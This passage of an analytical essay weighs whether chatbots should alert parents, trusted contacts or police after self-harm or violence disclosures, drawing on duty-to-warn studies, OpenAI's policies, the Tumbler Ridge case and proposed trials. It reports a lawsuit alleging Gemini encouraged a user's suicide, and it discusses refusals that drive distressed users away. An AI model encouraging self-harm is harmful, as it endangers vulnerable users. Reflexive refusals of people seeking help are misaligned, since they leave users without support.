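Only states whose law changed during the study provide information about $\alpha$. California, where the duty began, had it throughout the study, so its data provide no information about the duty's effect.

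In the dissertation, Edwards estimates that killings rose by about 6% if a law counts from the year it passed (margin of error roughly zero to 12%) and by just under 5% if it counts from its first full year (1% to 9%). Leaving out killings of strangers, whom a patient could rarely have named in advance, raised the estimates to about 13% and 10%, as one would expect if the duty was responsible.

### What the 5% depends on

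The comparison works only if, after adjusting for the other variables and each state's own trend, homicide in the states that adopted the duty would otherwise have followed the same path as in other states. This is a strong assumption for the 1980s. About half the states had adopted some rule by 1986, and crack cocaine was reaching American cities in that period at different times and with different severity. Edwards included an index of crack use based on drug deaths and cocaine arrests, but acknowledges that good measures are scarce.

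States might also have adopted these laws because violence was already rising. He checked this by testing whether a law seemed to affect homicide two years before it existed, and found no significant sign that it did. Laws created by courts also had similar results to laws passed by legislatures. This is some evidence against the explanation, because a court can't respond to a crime wave until it has a suitable lawsuit.

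He then ran the model on crimes that a duty to warn should not affect. For robbery, car theft and larceny, only three of 30 estimates were significant at the 10% level, the number expected by chance. A separate test on manslaughter also found almost no sign of an effect, but one of its estimates has a margin of error from about a 15% fall to a 25% rise, so the test could easily have missed a false effect of 5%.

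Other results in the dissertation fit the theory less well. In the four states whose courts had only indicated that they would impose a duty, the estimated effect is a 16% fall in killings by people other than strangers, more than twice its standard error. Some other difference in those states seems a more likely explanation than a vague threat of liability working better than a real one. The estimate for laws that merely permit a warning is close to zero, with a margin of about 10 percentage points either way. Edwards recommends such laws over mandatory ones, but his data can't establish that they are safer.

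The size of the effect is also surprising. He cites research from the United Kingdom in which people with recent contact with mental health services committed about 10% of homicides. If the American share was similar and the law affected only these people, the number of homicides they committed would have had to rise by half to raise the total by 5%. The required increase would be smaller if the law also kept other dangerous people from ever seeing a therapist.

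Economists have since learned that this type of model can mislead when states adopt a law at different times and the law's effect changes over time, because the model partly uses early adopters as the comparison group for later ones. Nobody appears to have published a reply to Edwards or repeated his analysis with newer methods. The 5% is a serious estimate, but it comes from one researcher, and basing a policy on it alone would be risky.

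Even if the 5% figure is right, patients may not have been concealing anything. Therapists might instead have turned dangerous patients away or stopped asking about violence, and Edwards says he can't separate these explanations. In one survey he cites, 60% of therapists thought patients had become at least somewhat more reluctant to discuss sensitive information, but therapists who disliked the law had a reason to report this. Weinstock, Bonnici and Seroussi point out in a letter about the California duty that, in rare situations, warning a potential victim is itself likely to increase the danger.

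### Teenage suicide in the same states

Edwards (2013), in *Tarasoff, duty to warn laws, and suicide*, estimated that teenage suicides rose by about 9% in states with these laws, while adult suicides did not change. This is the only one of these studies to measure suicide, but the laws concern threats to other people, so a suicidal teenager who threatened nobody would usually not have triggered the duty to warn.

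Teenagers may not have known that, or may have heard only that therapists now tell people what their patients say. They also have more reason than adults to worry that a parent will find out, as Shaw and colleagues' participants did. But if the laws had made therapy worse in general, adults should have suffered too. Edwards uses the adult result to measure that general effect and the teenage result to measure how the threat of reporting changes what happens between therapist and patient. This division is debatable because adults can also fear a report. Teenage suicides are also much rarer than adult ones, so their rates vary more from year to year.

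The two studies support each other less than they seem to, because both rely on the same author's work on the same laws. An error in dating or classifying the laws could affect both. The homicide model also controls for each state's suicide rate. If the laws raise suicide, that rate is partly a result of the laws, and controlling for it could distort the homicide estimate.

### What carries over to chatbots

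When a chatbot refuses to talk, nobody calls the police or a parent, and the user can open a different chatbot within a minute. The worst outcomes in the research on partner violence, such as losing children or facing an angrier partner, happened because somebody else found out. A refusal can't cause those outcomes, nor can it lead to a restraining order or a way out of a violent relationship, as some of the Norwegian reports did. So neither the 51.2% who were much worse off nor the 64% who were better off is a useful estimate of how a refusal affects people.

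The 35% figure counts hotline users who had avoided someone at any time in the past. It doesn't measure how many people would stop talking to a particular chatbot because its classifier became more sensitive. So although 35% is far above the 11.1% loss of users at which raising sensitivity from 80% to 90% stops being worthwhile, it doesn't show that the change would fail to be worthwhile.

The research is more useful for understanding what happens before someone discloses. People stayed silent because they misunderstood the rules, and because they thought their friends had reporting duties that they probably didn't have. Chatbot users could also misunderstand what a company does with a flagged conversation, so it is worth asking them what they expect to happen, as well as checking that the written policy is mild.

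Explaining the rules can also inhibit disclosure. Most of the hotline users who received a warning then changed what they said. A chatbot's notice would probably have a smaller effect, since the hotline warnings came from a person who might have to report what they heard. But hiding the rules is not a good alternative. One 16-year-old in the study by Shaw and colleagues learned only at the hospital that staff would report her assault to child protection. She got medical care that she would probably have avoided had she known, but she lost the chance to decide for herself. A company that kept quiet about human review might get more honest messages until users found out.

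A chatbot that can contact someone is much closer to a mandatory reporter than one that only refuses, and it would be closer still if AI companies had a similar legal duty, as some have proposed. It also matters who is contacted and whether the user agreed to it. Alerting a trusted contact whom the user chose in advance resembles the Norwegian reports that people had agreed to, while automatically messaging a parent is close to what many of the teenagers in Shaw and colleagues' study most feared.

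The person writing about the night in March has a therapist and is deciding how much of the plan to write down. If they believe the chatbot might report them, they could leave the plan out of the conversation. The draft they take to their next session might then leave it out too, and the therapist would know less than if the person had never used the chatbot.

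## Deciding whether a chatbot should alert anyone

After a disclosure, the company behind a chatbot can let the user decide what to do or involve someone else. The table shows how OpenAI handles the main options, ordered roughly from least to most intrusive.

| Who gets involved | Who decides | What the user knows beforehand | What a false alarm costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A crisis line shown on screen | The user, who can ignore it | Nothing happens unless they call | Irritation, or a feeling of being brushed off |
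| A contact the user chose | OpenAI's reviewers | Who may hear, and that a review may follow | An awkward talk, and a contact who may take the next alert less seriously |
| A parent | OpenAI's reviewers | That the accounts are linked and alerts exist | The parent learns something the teenager wanted to keep private |
| A human reviewer | A classifier | That company policy allows it | A stranger reads a private conversation |
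| The police | OpenAI's reviewers, then the police | Only the general policy | A police visit or detention |

OpenAI's staff review a case before the contact or parent hears anything, so a user who wants a friend to get alerts must also accept that strangers may read the conversation. People would disagree about which intrusion is worse. A teenager who dreads their mother's reaction might much prefer that a stranger find out, while someone who worries about data might prefer a sister.

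Review reduces false alarms. The hypothetical classifier with 99% specificity flagged 1,350 people correctly and 9,985 by mistake. If reviewers confirmed 90% of the correct flags and let through 10% of the mistaken ones, about 1,200 alerts would be justified and about 1,000 would not. That is far better than the classifier alone, but nearly half of the friends and parents alerted would still get a frightening message by mistake.

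Real reviewers may do better or worse than this. Platformer reports that OpenAI's panel of physicians and psychologists disagreed as much as 29% of the time about whether a ChatGPT reply was desirable, and deciding whether to alert someone's mother is probably no easier.

### OpenAI's rules for self-harm

In August 2025, OpenAI was not referring self-harm cases to the police. But a month later, it wrote in *Introducing parental controls* (2025) that it was working out when to contact the police or emergency services about a teenager, for example if there was an imminent threat to life and it could not reach a parent. ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns* quotes Sam Altman as saying that in such cases "it may be very reasonable for us to call authorities".

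When OpenAI set out its police policy in April 2026, it gave harm to others as the only ground for a referral. It did not repeat its earlier statement about self-harm or say whether the exception for teenagers still applied. OpenAI probably still doesn't report suicidal adults to the police. But a 16-year-old who wants to know whether the police might come to their home would struggle to find a clear answer, and could easily come across MindSite News' *OpenAI launches parental safety controls for ChatGPT after a teen’s death*, which describes alerts to "parents and law enforcement".

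The rules for alerting parents are clearer. According to OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, a parent gets alerts only if the parent and teenager have both agreed to link their accounts. Alerts are then on by default. The parent can't read the conversations, and an alert contains only what OpenAI thinks the parent needs to know. The teenager can unlink the accounts at any time, but OpenAI tells the parent, so unlinking may prompt the questions the teenager hoped to avoid.

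OpenAI acknowledges that it will sometimes alert a parent when there is no real danger, and considers that better than staying silent. This is probably right for a teenager with a calm and loving parent, but much less clearly so for one whose distress is about the parent, or who is gay and lives in a hostile home. Leaving the transcript out of the alert helps, though the parent will still ask what the conversation was about.

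A growing number of subjects can lead a chatbot company to alert a parent. In July 2026 OpenAI started telling parents when it bans a linked teenager for violating its rules on violence, and NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026) reports that the company planned to add alerts about eating disorders. Each addition may be sensible, but together they give teenagers more to think about before they mention anything to a chatbot.

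*Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature for adults that OpenAI launched in May 2026. The user names one adult, who has a week to accept. If the monitoring system later detects a serious concern about self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways for the user to start a conversation with them. Reviewers then look at the case, ideally within an hour. If they share the concern, the contact gets a brief message saying that self-harm came up in a worrying way and encouraging them to check in with the user.

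OpenAI also promises not to send the conversation for this review or notify the contact unless the user has seen the warning. This may be the most valuable part of the design for people who fear hidden consequences, because if they see no warning, they can tell that no alert is coming. The warning also gives them a chance to call the contact before OpenAI sends its message. However, the promise covers only Trusted Contact. OpenAI's staff also review conversations flagged for possible violence, and the company describes no similar warning for those.

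### Finding the trusted contact setting

Trusted Contact can help only people who have switched it on, and many users may not know it exists. For NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), reporter Rhitu Chatterjee checked with her editor and several other users, none of whom had received a notice about it. A colleague then signed up as a new user and spoke to ChatGPT by voice. Nothing during set-up mentioned the feature, and when she asked about it, ChatGPT suggested she might be thinking of another app.

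OpenAI told NPR that the feature did not yet work in voice mode, and that ChatGPT "may" suggest it to someone who types about suicidal thoughts. The company described adoption as good but gave no figures. If 5% of the 1.2 million people who show signs of suicidal planning each week had named a contact, OpenAI could alert someone about 60,000 of them but not about the other 1.14 million. The 5% is invented, and the true share could be lower among people at risk, since some of them have nobody to name.

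Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that OpenAI should ideally offer the feature to all users before any emergency. Similarly, people who had experienced suicidal thoughts or survived attempts told Ursula Whiteside in focus groups that they wanted to choose someone while they were thinking clearly. Whiteside found the set-up easy but thought it might be harder for someone who was very upset.

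The participants in those focus groups came from peer support groups, so they had already told other people about their suicidal thoughts. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, doubts that people who have told nobody will respond to a chatbot's suggestion, because many believe they are a burden. She still thinks the feature gives people another chance at human support.

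Asking everyone at sign-up who should be alerted seems better than hiding the option in a menu. Being asked might remind some users that the system monitors for signs of suicide, and a few might then say less. But they would learn about the monitoring when they can choose who is alerted, which is gentler than learning about it from a news story about the police.

### Tumbler Ridge and threats to other people

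The strongest pressure on AI companies to alert the authorities comes from a mass shooting. On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed six people at her former school, five of them children aged 12 or 13, and took her own life.

OpenAI had banned her account eight months earlier. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI said that its automated system had detected the account and that reviewers had considered telling the police. They decided against it because they saw no credible and imminent planning. Engadget's *OpenAI will notify authorities of credible threats* reports that a second account was discovered later. A ban is therefore a poor substitute for a referral when someone is dangerous, because the person may continue elsewhere.

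*More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026) describes how Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI's executives and threatened regulation if the company did not change. According to The Logic, OpenAI then told the government that it would refer the same account to the police under its new rules. OpenAI no longer requires a user to reveal a target, a weapon and a time before it can treat a threat as imminent.

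British Columbia sued OpenAI and Altman in September. Bot Mutiny's *B.C. Sues OpenAI Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026) reports the province's allegation that safety staff recommended contacting the police and that Altman and other leaders overruled them. If that is true, the classifier and human review worked as intended, and the failure was the leaders' decision to overrule the staff.

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026 and says they are helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company did not disclose how many led to charges or how the total compares with earlier quarters. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many of the referrals were false alarms.

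In one of OpenAI's two examples of a referral, a Brazilian farmer had allegedly discussed killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The authorities held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and a ban on approaching his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and objects that OpenAI handed over only his side of the conversation. The referral may have saved a child if the accusation is true, but if it is false, a man was detained because of something he typed.

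A potential victim has no say in what someone tells a chatbot and may have no other protection, which is a strong reason to override the user's wishes. When users are a danger only to themselves, the company would break the trust of the person it wants to save. Reporting suicide risk would also produce far more cases. OpenAI makes about 15 referrals a week, but if it reported even 1% of the 1.2 million users who show signs of suicidal planning, it would send police 12,000 cases a week.

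The two policies can still conflict in one conversation. In October, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when someone appears fixated on seriously harming another person, and may pause the account if this keeps happening (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits*, 2026). Many new mothers have unwanted thoughts about hurting their baby that horrify them and that they don't want to act on. If a mother keeps bringing up these thoughts because she is frightened, a classifier could flag her as fixated. Ending the chat would confirm her fear that she is dangerous and might stop her from telling a doctor.

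### Should the law require a warning?

*Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026) proposes a legal framework for reporting serious online threats. According to the paper, OpenAI did not break Canadian law by not reporting Van Rootselaar, and would not have broken American law either. Geist would rather have more transparency about what companies do than a duty to report people to the police.

In the lawsuits over the shooting, OpenAI denies that it already has any such duty. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) describes the company's argument that it does not have the "special duty to warn" that a psychotherapist has when a patient threatens an identifiable person. OpenAI also says ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. As in Raine, such counts show that the model kept responding to the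 danger, but the plaintiffs complain that nobody outside the company heard about it.

In *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, the legal scholar Anat Lior (2026) argues for a limited duty, starting with conversations that a company's own systems have flagged as dangerous. Courts could then ask whether the company responded carelessly to what it knew, without first deciding whether a chatbot is a defective product. She admits that violence is hard to predict, that false alarms would be common among so many users, and that users often name no victim. A broad duty could also tempt companies to stop monitoring so that they know less, though she expects courts to reject ignorance as an excuse.

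Lior argues that a duty to warn might suit AI companies better than therapists, because people online have weaker legal claims to confidentiality. That makes a warning easier to justify in court, but it does little to address the concern that warnings deter people from seeking help. People decide what to reveal according to who they think will hear it, whatever their legal rights. Edwards estimated that a mandatory duty on therapists was followed by more homicides and teenage suicides, so a legislature should at least consider that a duty on AI companies might backfire in the same way.

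Lior is also open to extending the duty to self-harm, with warnings going to the authorities or a designated relative, depending on the user's age and circumstances. She cites a lawsuit against Google by Jonathan Gavalas's father, who alleges that the company's Gemini chatbot encouraged his son to kill himself. According to the complaint, Google's systems flagged the account 38 times in five weeks, but the company never restricted it. Lior acknowledges that deciding whom to tell about a suicidal adult may be hard, and suggests that users might have to name an emergency contact. Requiring a contact would solve the problem of low adoption, but someone who wanted privacy could name a person who never checks their messages.

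### What state laws require

American states have so far mostly legislated for the least intrusive option. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have and publish a protocol for suicidal ideation and self-harm. When a user expresses such thoughts, the operator must refer them to a crisis service but does not have to tell a relative or the police. It is arguable whether the law covers a general assistant like ChatGPT, because it defines a companion chatbot partly by its ability to meet social needs and sustain a relationship.

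Nearly a dozen states now have such laws, according to Hanson's analysis for the Future of Privacy Forum, *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*. State attorneys general usually enforce them, but individuals can also sue in California, New Hampshire, Oregon and Washington.

Several of the laws require operators to use "evidence-based methods" to detect or measure suicidal ideation, without defining the phrase. Hanson knows of no accurate and widely validated method that works at scale outside clinical settings. Researchers have tried analysing people's language and sending them short surveys throughout the day, but both depend on what people choose to report. Connecticut's SB 5 will instead require "clinical best practices and expertise" in responding to users, which is hardly more precise.

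The laws also set no threshold for ending a conversation. Legislators would have had trouble choosing one, since scores from different classifiers aren't comparable and a number written into law would soon be out of date. This helps honest users, because no operator has to cut them off at a particular score. But without a clear threshold, a company that fears lawsuits may flag almost everything.

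Reporting requirements could push in the same direction. Under SB 243, operators must tell the state each year, starting in July 2027, how many crisis referrals they issued. The count will include unnecessary banners but not people the system missed. Hanson describes a person who wrote that they had wondered about death lately, but not how or when it would happen. The model treated this as philosophy and offered no crisis resources. A regulator who saw only the annual total would not learn of that failure, and might take a high total as a sign of diligence.

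Privacy law complicates detection further. In Washington and Connecticut, an inference that someone is suicidal can count as health data even if the person never said so, and both states restrict what companies may do with such data. Oregon's law covers self-harm "intent", which operators often have to infer. An operator could therefore face claims both for failing to detect that a user is suicidal and for recording that inference.

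### Sophie Rottenberg and the case for alerts

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old public health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. Her parents knew she was anxious and sleeping badly, and by Thanksgiving she had used the word depression. Neither they, her best friend, nor her therapist knew she was suicidal. Months later the friend asked to look at Sophie's laptop and found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with ChatGPT, which had been playing a therapist called Harry.

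NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports that ChatGPT recommended the 988 line to Laura Reiley's daughter, though it is unclear whether she ever contacted it. Reiley believes the chatbot kept her daughter from opening up to other people. Wilcox told NPR that someone who intends to die needs to reach a person trained to assess the risk and get them into care, and that chatbots don't make that connection.

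Most of the alerts now on offer would probably not have reached her parents, much as a reader may wish that something had. She was an adult, so parental controls would not have applied. Trusted Contact did not exist yet, and she might never have switched it on, because she was hiding her suicidal thoughts from everyone close to her. Only an alert that she could not refuse would reliably have reached her family, and if she had known about it, she might not have told Harry about those thoughts either.

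Whether that would have been worse depends on how much good the private conversations did. Let $c$ be the average benefit of confiding in a chatbot when nobody else finds out, and $b$ the average extra benefit of having alerts, after subtracting the harm from false alarms. If a share $q$ of people stop confiding because of the alerts, and they get no help elsewhere, the alerts do more good than harm when $(1-q)(c+b) > c$. If both benefits are positive, this means

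$$q < \frac{b}{b+c}$$

If an alert adds as much benefit as the conversation itself, compulsory alerts are worth having even if nearly half of people fall silent. If it adds a quarter as much, they are worth having only if fewer than 20% do. If Reiley is right that the conversations replaced human help, $c$ was negative in her daughter's case, so her daughter would have lost nothing by staying silent with the chatbot and might have told someone else instead.

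Opponents and supporters of alerts may therefore agree on how many users would stop confiding but disagree on whether it matters. The formula also uses averages, while the users who stop confiding could well be those who hide their thoughts most carefully. An alert might have been the only way anyone would find out what they were thinking.

Some people would probably hold back from a chatbot that could alert someone, given therapy clients' fear of being hospitalized and young adults' wish for anonymity. But this doesn't show that far fewer people would confide in it, and those who want someone to step in might even say more.

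### What schools learned from monitoring pupils

American schools have had nearly compulsory alerts for years. Companies such as Gaggle and GoGuardian sell software that scans what pupils write on school accounts or devices and alerts staff to signs of self-harm or violence, and pupils usually can't opt out.

The false-alarm rate is high, though lower than the base rate alone might suggest. In 2025 the Associated Press analysed records from Lawrence, Kansas, where Gaggle had flagged more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including over 200 from homework. A former pupil said the software had flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". The person writing about the night in March for their therapist could easily be flagged by mistake in the same way.

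Roughly one in three alerts concerned something the officials thought worth their attention, but that includes all kinds of trouble, not only suicide risk. Unlike OpenAI's reviewers, the officials could also call the pupil in and ask. Nobody knows how many at-risk pupils the software missed.

The Associated Press also reported that in Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, about one for every seven alerts. These hospitalisations may have saved some pupils' lives. But any pupil who heard about a classmate's hospitalisation had a good reason to avoid writing about similar thoughts on a school laptop.

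In a 2021 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, about six in ten students agreed that they do not share their true thoughts or ideas because they know someone is monitoring what they do online. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the question did not mention suicide, agreeing with a statement takes little effort, and some students may be holding back only trivial things, such as a joke about a teacher. Still, it suggests that self-censorship under monitoring is common enough to take seriously.

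The benefits have not been measured any better. Ayer and colleagues found in a 2023 RAND report that no research had comprehensively examined how this kind of software affects youth suicide prevention. School staff have described alerts about pupils nobody had known were at risk, the kind of alert Reiley wishes there had been. Thousands of schools have used the software for years, but the evidence for and against it still consists mainly of individual cases and surveys.

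Schools' experience with monitoring is also hard to apply directly to chatbots. A pupil can keep private thoughts off a school laptop and type them into a phone at home, which limits the harm of monitoring the laptop. If every major chatbot alerted someone, people who wanted privacy would have few alternatives.

### Which alerts to offer

For adults who are a danger only to themselves, the Norwegian evidence on reporting best supports an alert that they have agreed to in advance and that comes with a warning. A serious drawback is that it would miss people like Sophie Rottenberg. A company could miss fewer of them by suggesting a contact early and more than once, and by helping users send a message themselves. In 2025, OpenAI was considering one-click messages with suggested wording. Someone who would never let a company write to their brother might still press a button that sends him "Can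 you call me tonight?"

Calling emergency services is harder to rule out when a user says that a suicide attempt is under way. The user may have only minutes left, and the chance of survival matters more than the loss of trust. A company that makes this exception should limit it to such cases and publish it in plain words, because people who have to guess at the rule may assume that any mention of suicide will bring the police.

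When a teenager's account is linked to a parent's, the company should explain to the teenager what the parent will and won't be told, and explain it again before sending an alert. A warning like the one adults get would give the teenager a chance to tell a parent first, or to tell the reviewers that home is not safe. If home is not safe, the reviewers would need someone else to contact, such as another relative or a school counsellor. OpenAI currently allows a teenager to link with only one parent or guardian at a time.

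## Testing whether a safeguard reduces disclosure

No published study appears to have measured what people disclose after a chatbot flags, refuses or redirects them. Researchers have counted refusals and interviewed people who received them, but none seem to have tracked whether flagged users mentioned suicidal thoughts again, to the chatbot or to anyone else. In their systematic review, *Generative AI Chatbot Responses to Suicide and Self-Harm*, Kelly, Franz and colleagues (2026) call for research on how chatbots' replies affect people over time. For now, the idea that a bad reply makes people disclose less rests on evidence about other behaviour, such as whether they keep typing or contact a crisis line.

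### Whether people write again after a refusal

The closest study of real users, Kireyev (2026) in *RAW*, covers refusals of all kinds. It uses old chat logs. An ordinary experiment would require answering some risky prompts that the company normally refuses, which is hard to justify. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same model can refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer it in another. One request for a story about cartoon characters appeared word for word in ten conversations, and GPT-4 Turbo refused it nine times and answered it once. If chance decides who gets the refusal, the difference in what users do next is the effect of refusing.

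Kireyev looked at whether users wrote again after the first reply. Thirteen combinations of model and dataset had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of them, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to continue, and in the other six it had no clear effect. A simple comparison of refused and answered users would have been badly wrong for some models, because people who send risky prompts often leave early whatever the reply. With Koala-13b, refused users were 21 points less likely to write again, but the gap shrank to 3 points after Kireyev adjusted for what they had asked, and the remaining gap could be due to chance.

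These results may not carry over to suicidal users. The prompts included anything that a moderation classifier scored as slightly risky, such as violent fiction, and the users came from two research platforms that attract enthusiasts and testers. Most of the models date from 2023 and 2024. Whether users keep typing is also a poor measure of disclosure. After GPT-3.5 Turbo refused users in one dataset, they retried or escalated the request in 78% of their non-empty next messages. A company that measured only engagement could mistake this persistence for satisfaction.

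A company could apply the method to its own self-harm conversations, but it works only where replies vary. Almost every first reply that Nepal and colleagues collected contained a referral, so there would be hardly any users who didn't get a referral to compare with those who did. The replies varied more in whether they also asked about the user's safety, and a company could study that from its logs. It would need an experiment to learn about replies that its chatbot never gives.

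### A randomised trial of crisis referrals

The closest experiment took place in 2017 on Koko, an app where anonymous users help each other with stressful situations. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment*, Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock studied 1,580 people whose posts Koko had flagged as a possible crisis. Everyone saw a list of crisis services. Half then continued as usual, while the app asked the other half how likely they were to use the services. Those who said they were unlikely to use them could choose reasons from a menu and read a short response to each.

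The most common reasons were "I just want to chat" (53%) and not wanting the police called (43%). People who worried about the police learned that crisis lines send emergency services in fewer than 1% of cases. About 11 hours later, 48.9% of the group with the extra questions said they had used a crisis service, compared with 39.8% of the other group. Only 41% of participants answered the follow-up, and if everyone else had used no service, the figures would be 20.5% and 16.1%.

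This is good evidence that a few sentences after a flag can change what people do. It doesn't establish which sentences mattered, since asking people how likely they were to call may have prompted some of them to do it. The researchers relied on self-reports and did not measure whether anyone posted about a crisis again. One of the researchers also co-founded Koko.

Some people in the trial may have denied being in crisis after they were flagged. About a third of flagged users said that Koko had misread them or that they had been writing about someone else. But among those who said Koko had misread them and who answered the follow-up, 41% reported using a crisis service, which is close to the overall rate. The researchers suspect that some of these people were in crisis, though others may have opened a link out of curiosity. The trial had no comparison group that Koko flagged without telling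 them, so it can't show whether the flag itself caused any denials.

### The wording of a referral

*I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 202 American adults with recent mental health concerns, suggests that whom a chatbot recommends may matter. Suggesting professional or crisis support had no detectable link with contacting a professional (odds ratio 1.09, where 1 means no link), but nearly nine in ten participants had received such a suggestion, which left few people for comparison. Participants whose chatbot suggested a friend, relative or peer had twice the odds of contacting a trusted person as those who received no such suggestion. However, a chatbot is more likely to suggest a sister to someone who has already mentioned one, so the suggestion itself may have had no effect.

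Participants ranked six possible replies to a disclosure of suicidal thoughts. On average, people with no suicidal thoughts in the past year clearly preferred crisis resources or a handoff to a human over continued conversation, while those with two or more markers of risk were almost evenly divided. A company that tested its wording only on ordinary users could therefore choose a reply that people at risk like less.

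*The Effect of Explicit Suicide Language in Engagement* (Onie, Armstrong and colleagues, 2024) found a similar split with search adverts in Australia. When people searched for terms such as "feeling so alone", they clicked on 5.1% of adverts that avoided the word "suicide" and 2.8% of those that used it. When the search expressed suicidal thoughts, 2.1% of the explicit adverts led to use of the linked website, compared with 1.1% of the others. The second result is based on only a few dozen people who used the site. The two sets of adverts also ran five months apart, so something other than the wording may have changed.

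Few people act on such messages. *Suicide Prevention Using Google Ads* (Onie, Berlinquette and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier American campaign that showed an advert for a suicide hotline 16,505 times and led to 101 calls. A trial that counted only calls would need a great many people.

*Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) reports an experiment in which people rated refusals with an explanation less harshly than direct ones on all seven measures. The experiment measured opinions about chatbots, but not what people confided afterwards. Nepal and colleagues cite research in which interventions improved attitudes towards seeking help but, on average, didn't change whether people sought it. So a company shouldn't assume that a reply people like will keep them talking about suicidal thoughts.

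### Who people think is reading

People seem to admit slightly more to a machine than to a person. *Precision and Disclosure in Text and Voice Interviews on Smartphones* describes an experiment in which people reported more socially undesirable behaviour to automated interviewers than to human ones. The type of interviewer accounted for only about 1% of the variation in answers, and the difference was reliable for some questions, such as how often people drank, but not others. Admitting to drinking also has much milder consequences than many people expect from admitting to a suicide plan.

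The evidence on hidden human observers is weaker. In *Look into my eyes*, a computer-animated character interviewed 53 eyewitnesses. The 39 who thought a hidden human controlled it gave an average of 54.8 correct details, and the 14 who thought a computer did gave 50.4, which is not a significant difference. However, the study could have missed a fairly large effect because the groups were small, and participants had formed these beliefs themselves. Witnesses also have little reason to fear what a hidden listener might do.

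It is hard to control who participants believe is reading their messages. In *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, people who chatted with a human through a computer agreed almost as strongly as chatbot users that they had been talking to a machine. Studies of whether human review deters disclosure should therefore ask participants who they thought would read their messages.

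Researchers could test, without deceiving anyone, whether human review of chatbot conversations reduces disclosure. They could recruit volunteers who have had suicidal thoughts but are not in crisis, and randomly assign each to a chatbot with or without staff review. All volunteers would read an accurate notice about whether staff review their conversations, then answer the same questions about their past. The difference in what the two groups disclosed would be a reasonable first estimate of the effect of human review, though people in crisis might react more strongly.

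### A trial among flagged users

A chatbot company could run a trial like the Koko trial that also measures later disclosure. It would enrol adults the first time its classifier flagged one of their messages for self-harm. The company would randomly assign each person one type of reply and use the same type in their later conversations, because if the type changed each time, it would be hard to tell how any one type affected disclosure.

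Clinicians would first agree on a minimum that every reply must meet. It would acknowledge the person's distress, give a working crisis number, and never accuse them of anything or describe a method. Anyone who said an attempt was under way would leave the trial and get the company's emergency response. The replies might then differ like this:

| Group | What the reply adds to the minimum |
|---|---|
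| Usual reply | Nothing |
| Barriers | "What would put you off calling?", then information that fits the answer |
| Someone they know | An offer to help write a message to a friend or relative |
| Continued conversation | An open question about what happened, and help with any safe request |

To test the effect of treating distress as a jailbreak, the company would enrol people whose message triggered both a jailbreak flag and a self-harm flag. No reply would describe a self-harm method. One group would be told plainly that the chatbot doesn't describe methods for anyone, and another would be told the same thing with an explanation and an offer to keep talking. If the company currently responds to these people with an accusation, clinicians would probably object to including that reply in the trial. The company could instead replace it in stages and compare users who already get the new reply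 with those who don't yet.

The main outcome could be whether a person discloses suicidal thoughts again in a new conversation within 30 days. Only new conversations should count, because a reply that asks about suicidal thoughts will prompt more answers about them in the same conversation. The company should also record who leaves the service and who opens a crisis link, and survey everyone about their wellbeing and any help they sought elsewhere. *A web-based video messaging intervention for suicide prevention in men*, a protocol for an Australian trial, similarly combines clicks on support services with a survey a week later.

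### How many people the trial needs

Suppose 40% of people who get the usual reply disclose again, and the company wants to detect a fall to 35%. The number needed in each group is roughly

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Here $p_1$ is 0.40 and $p_2$ is 0.35. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. The squared term is 7.84, the bracket is 0.4675 and the denominator is 0.0025, so each group needs about 1,470 people. An app that flagged users as quickly as Koko did could enrol both groups in about 11 weeks. ChatGPT could enrol them in a day, based on OpenAI's estimate of suicidal planning among its users.

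Detecting smaller effects takes far more people. A fall of 3 points, about the smallest clear effect in Kireyev's study, would take about 4,100 per group. False flags also increase the number needed. If only 12% of flagged users were at risk, as with the hypothetical classifier earlier, and the others never disclosed anything, the same 5-point fall would appear as a fall from 4.8% to 4.2% among all flagged users, which would take about 18,700 people per group to detect. A trial would need fewer people if it enrolled only those whose disclosure a stricter classifier or a clinician had confirmed before random assignment.

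No trial of this size could show which reply prevents more deaths. If one in 800 participants died by suicide, two groups of 1,470 would have about four deaths between them, and chance could easily put three of those in one group. The company would therefore have to judge the replies mainly by other outcomes, though it would still need a plan for responding to deaths.

### Recovery, silence and other chatbots

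Repeat disclosure may fall because people no longer have suicidal thoughts or because they have learned not to mention them. The table uses invented figures to show how either could produce the same fall from 40% to 35%.

| Share of each group | Usual reply | New reply, if it helps people recover | New reply, if it silences people |
|---|---|---|---|
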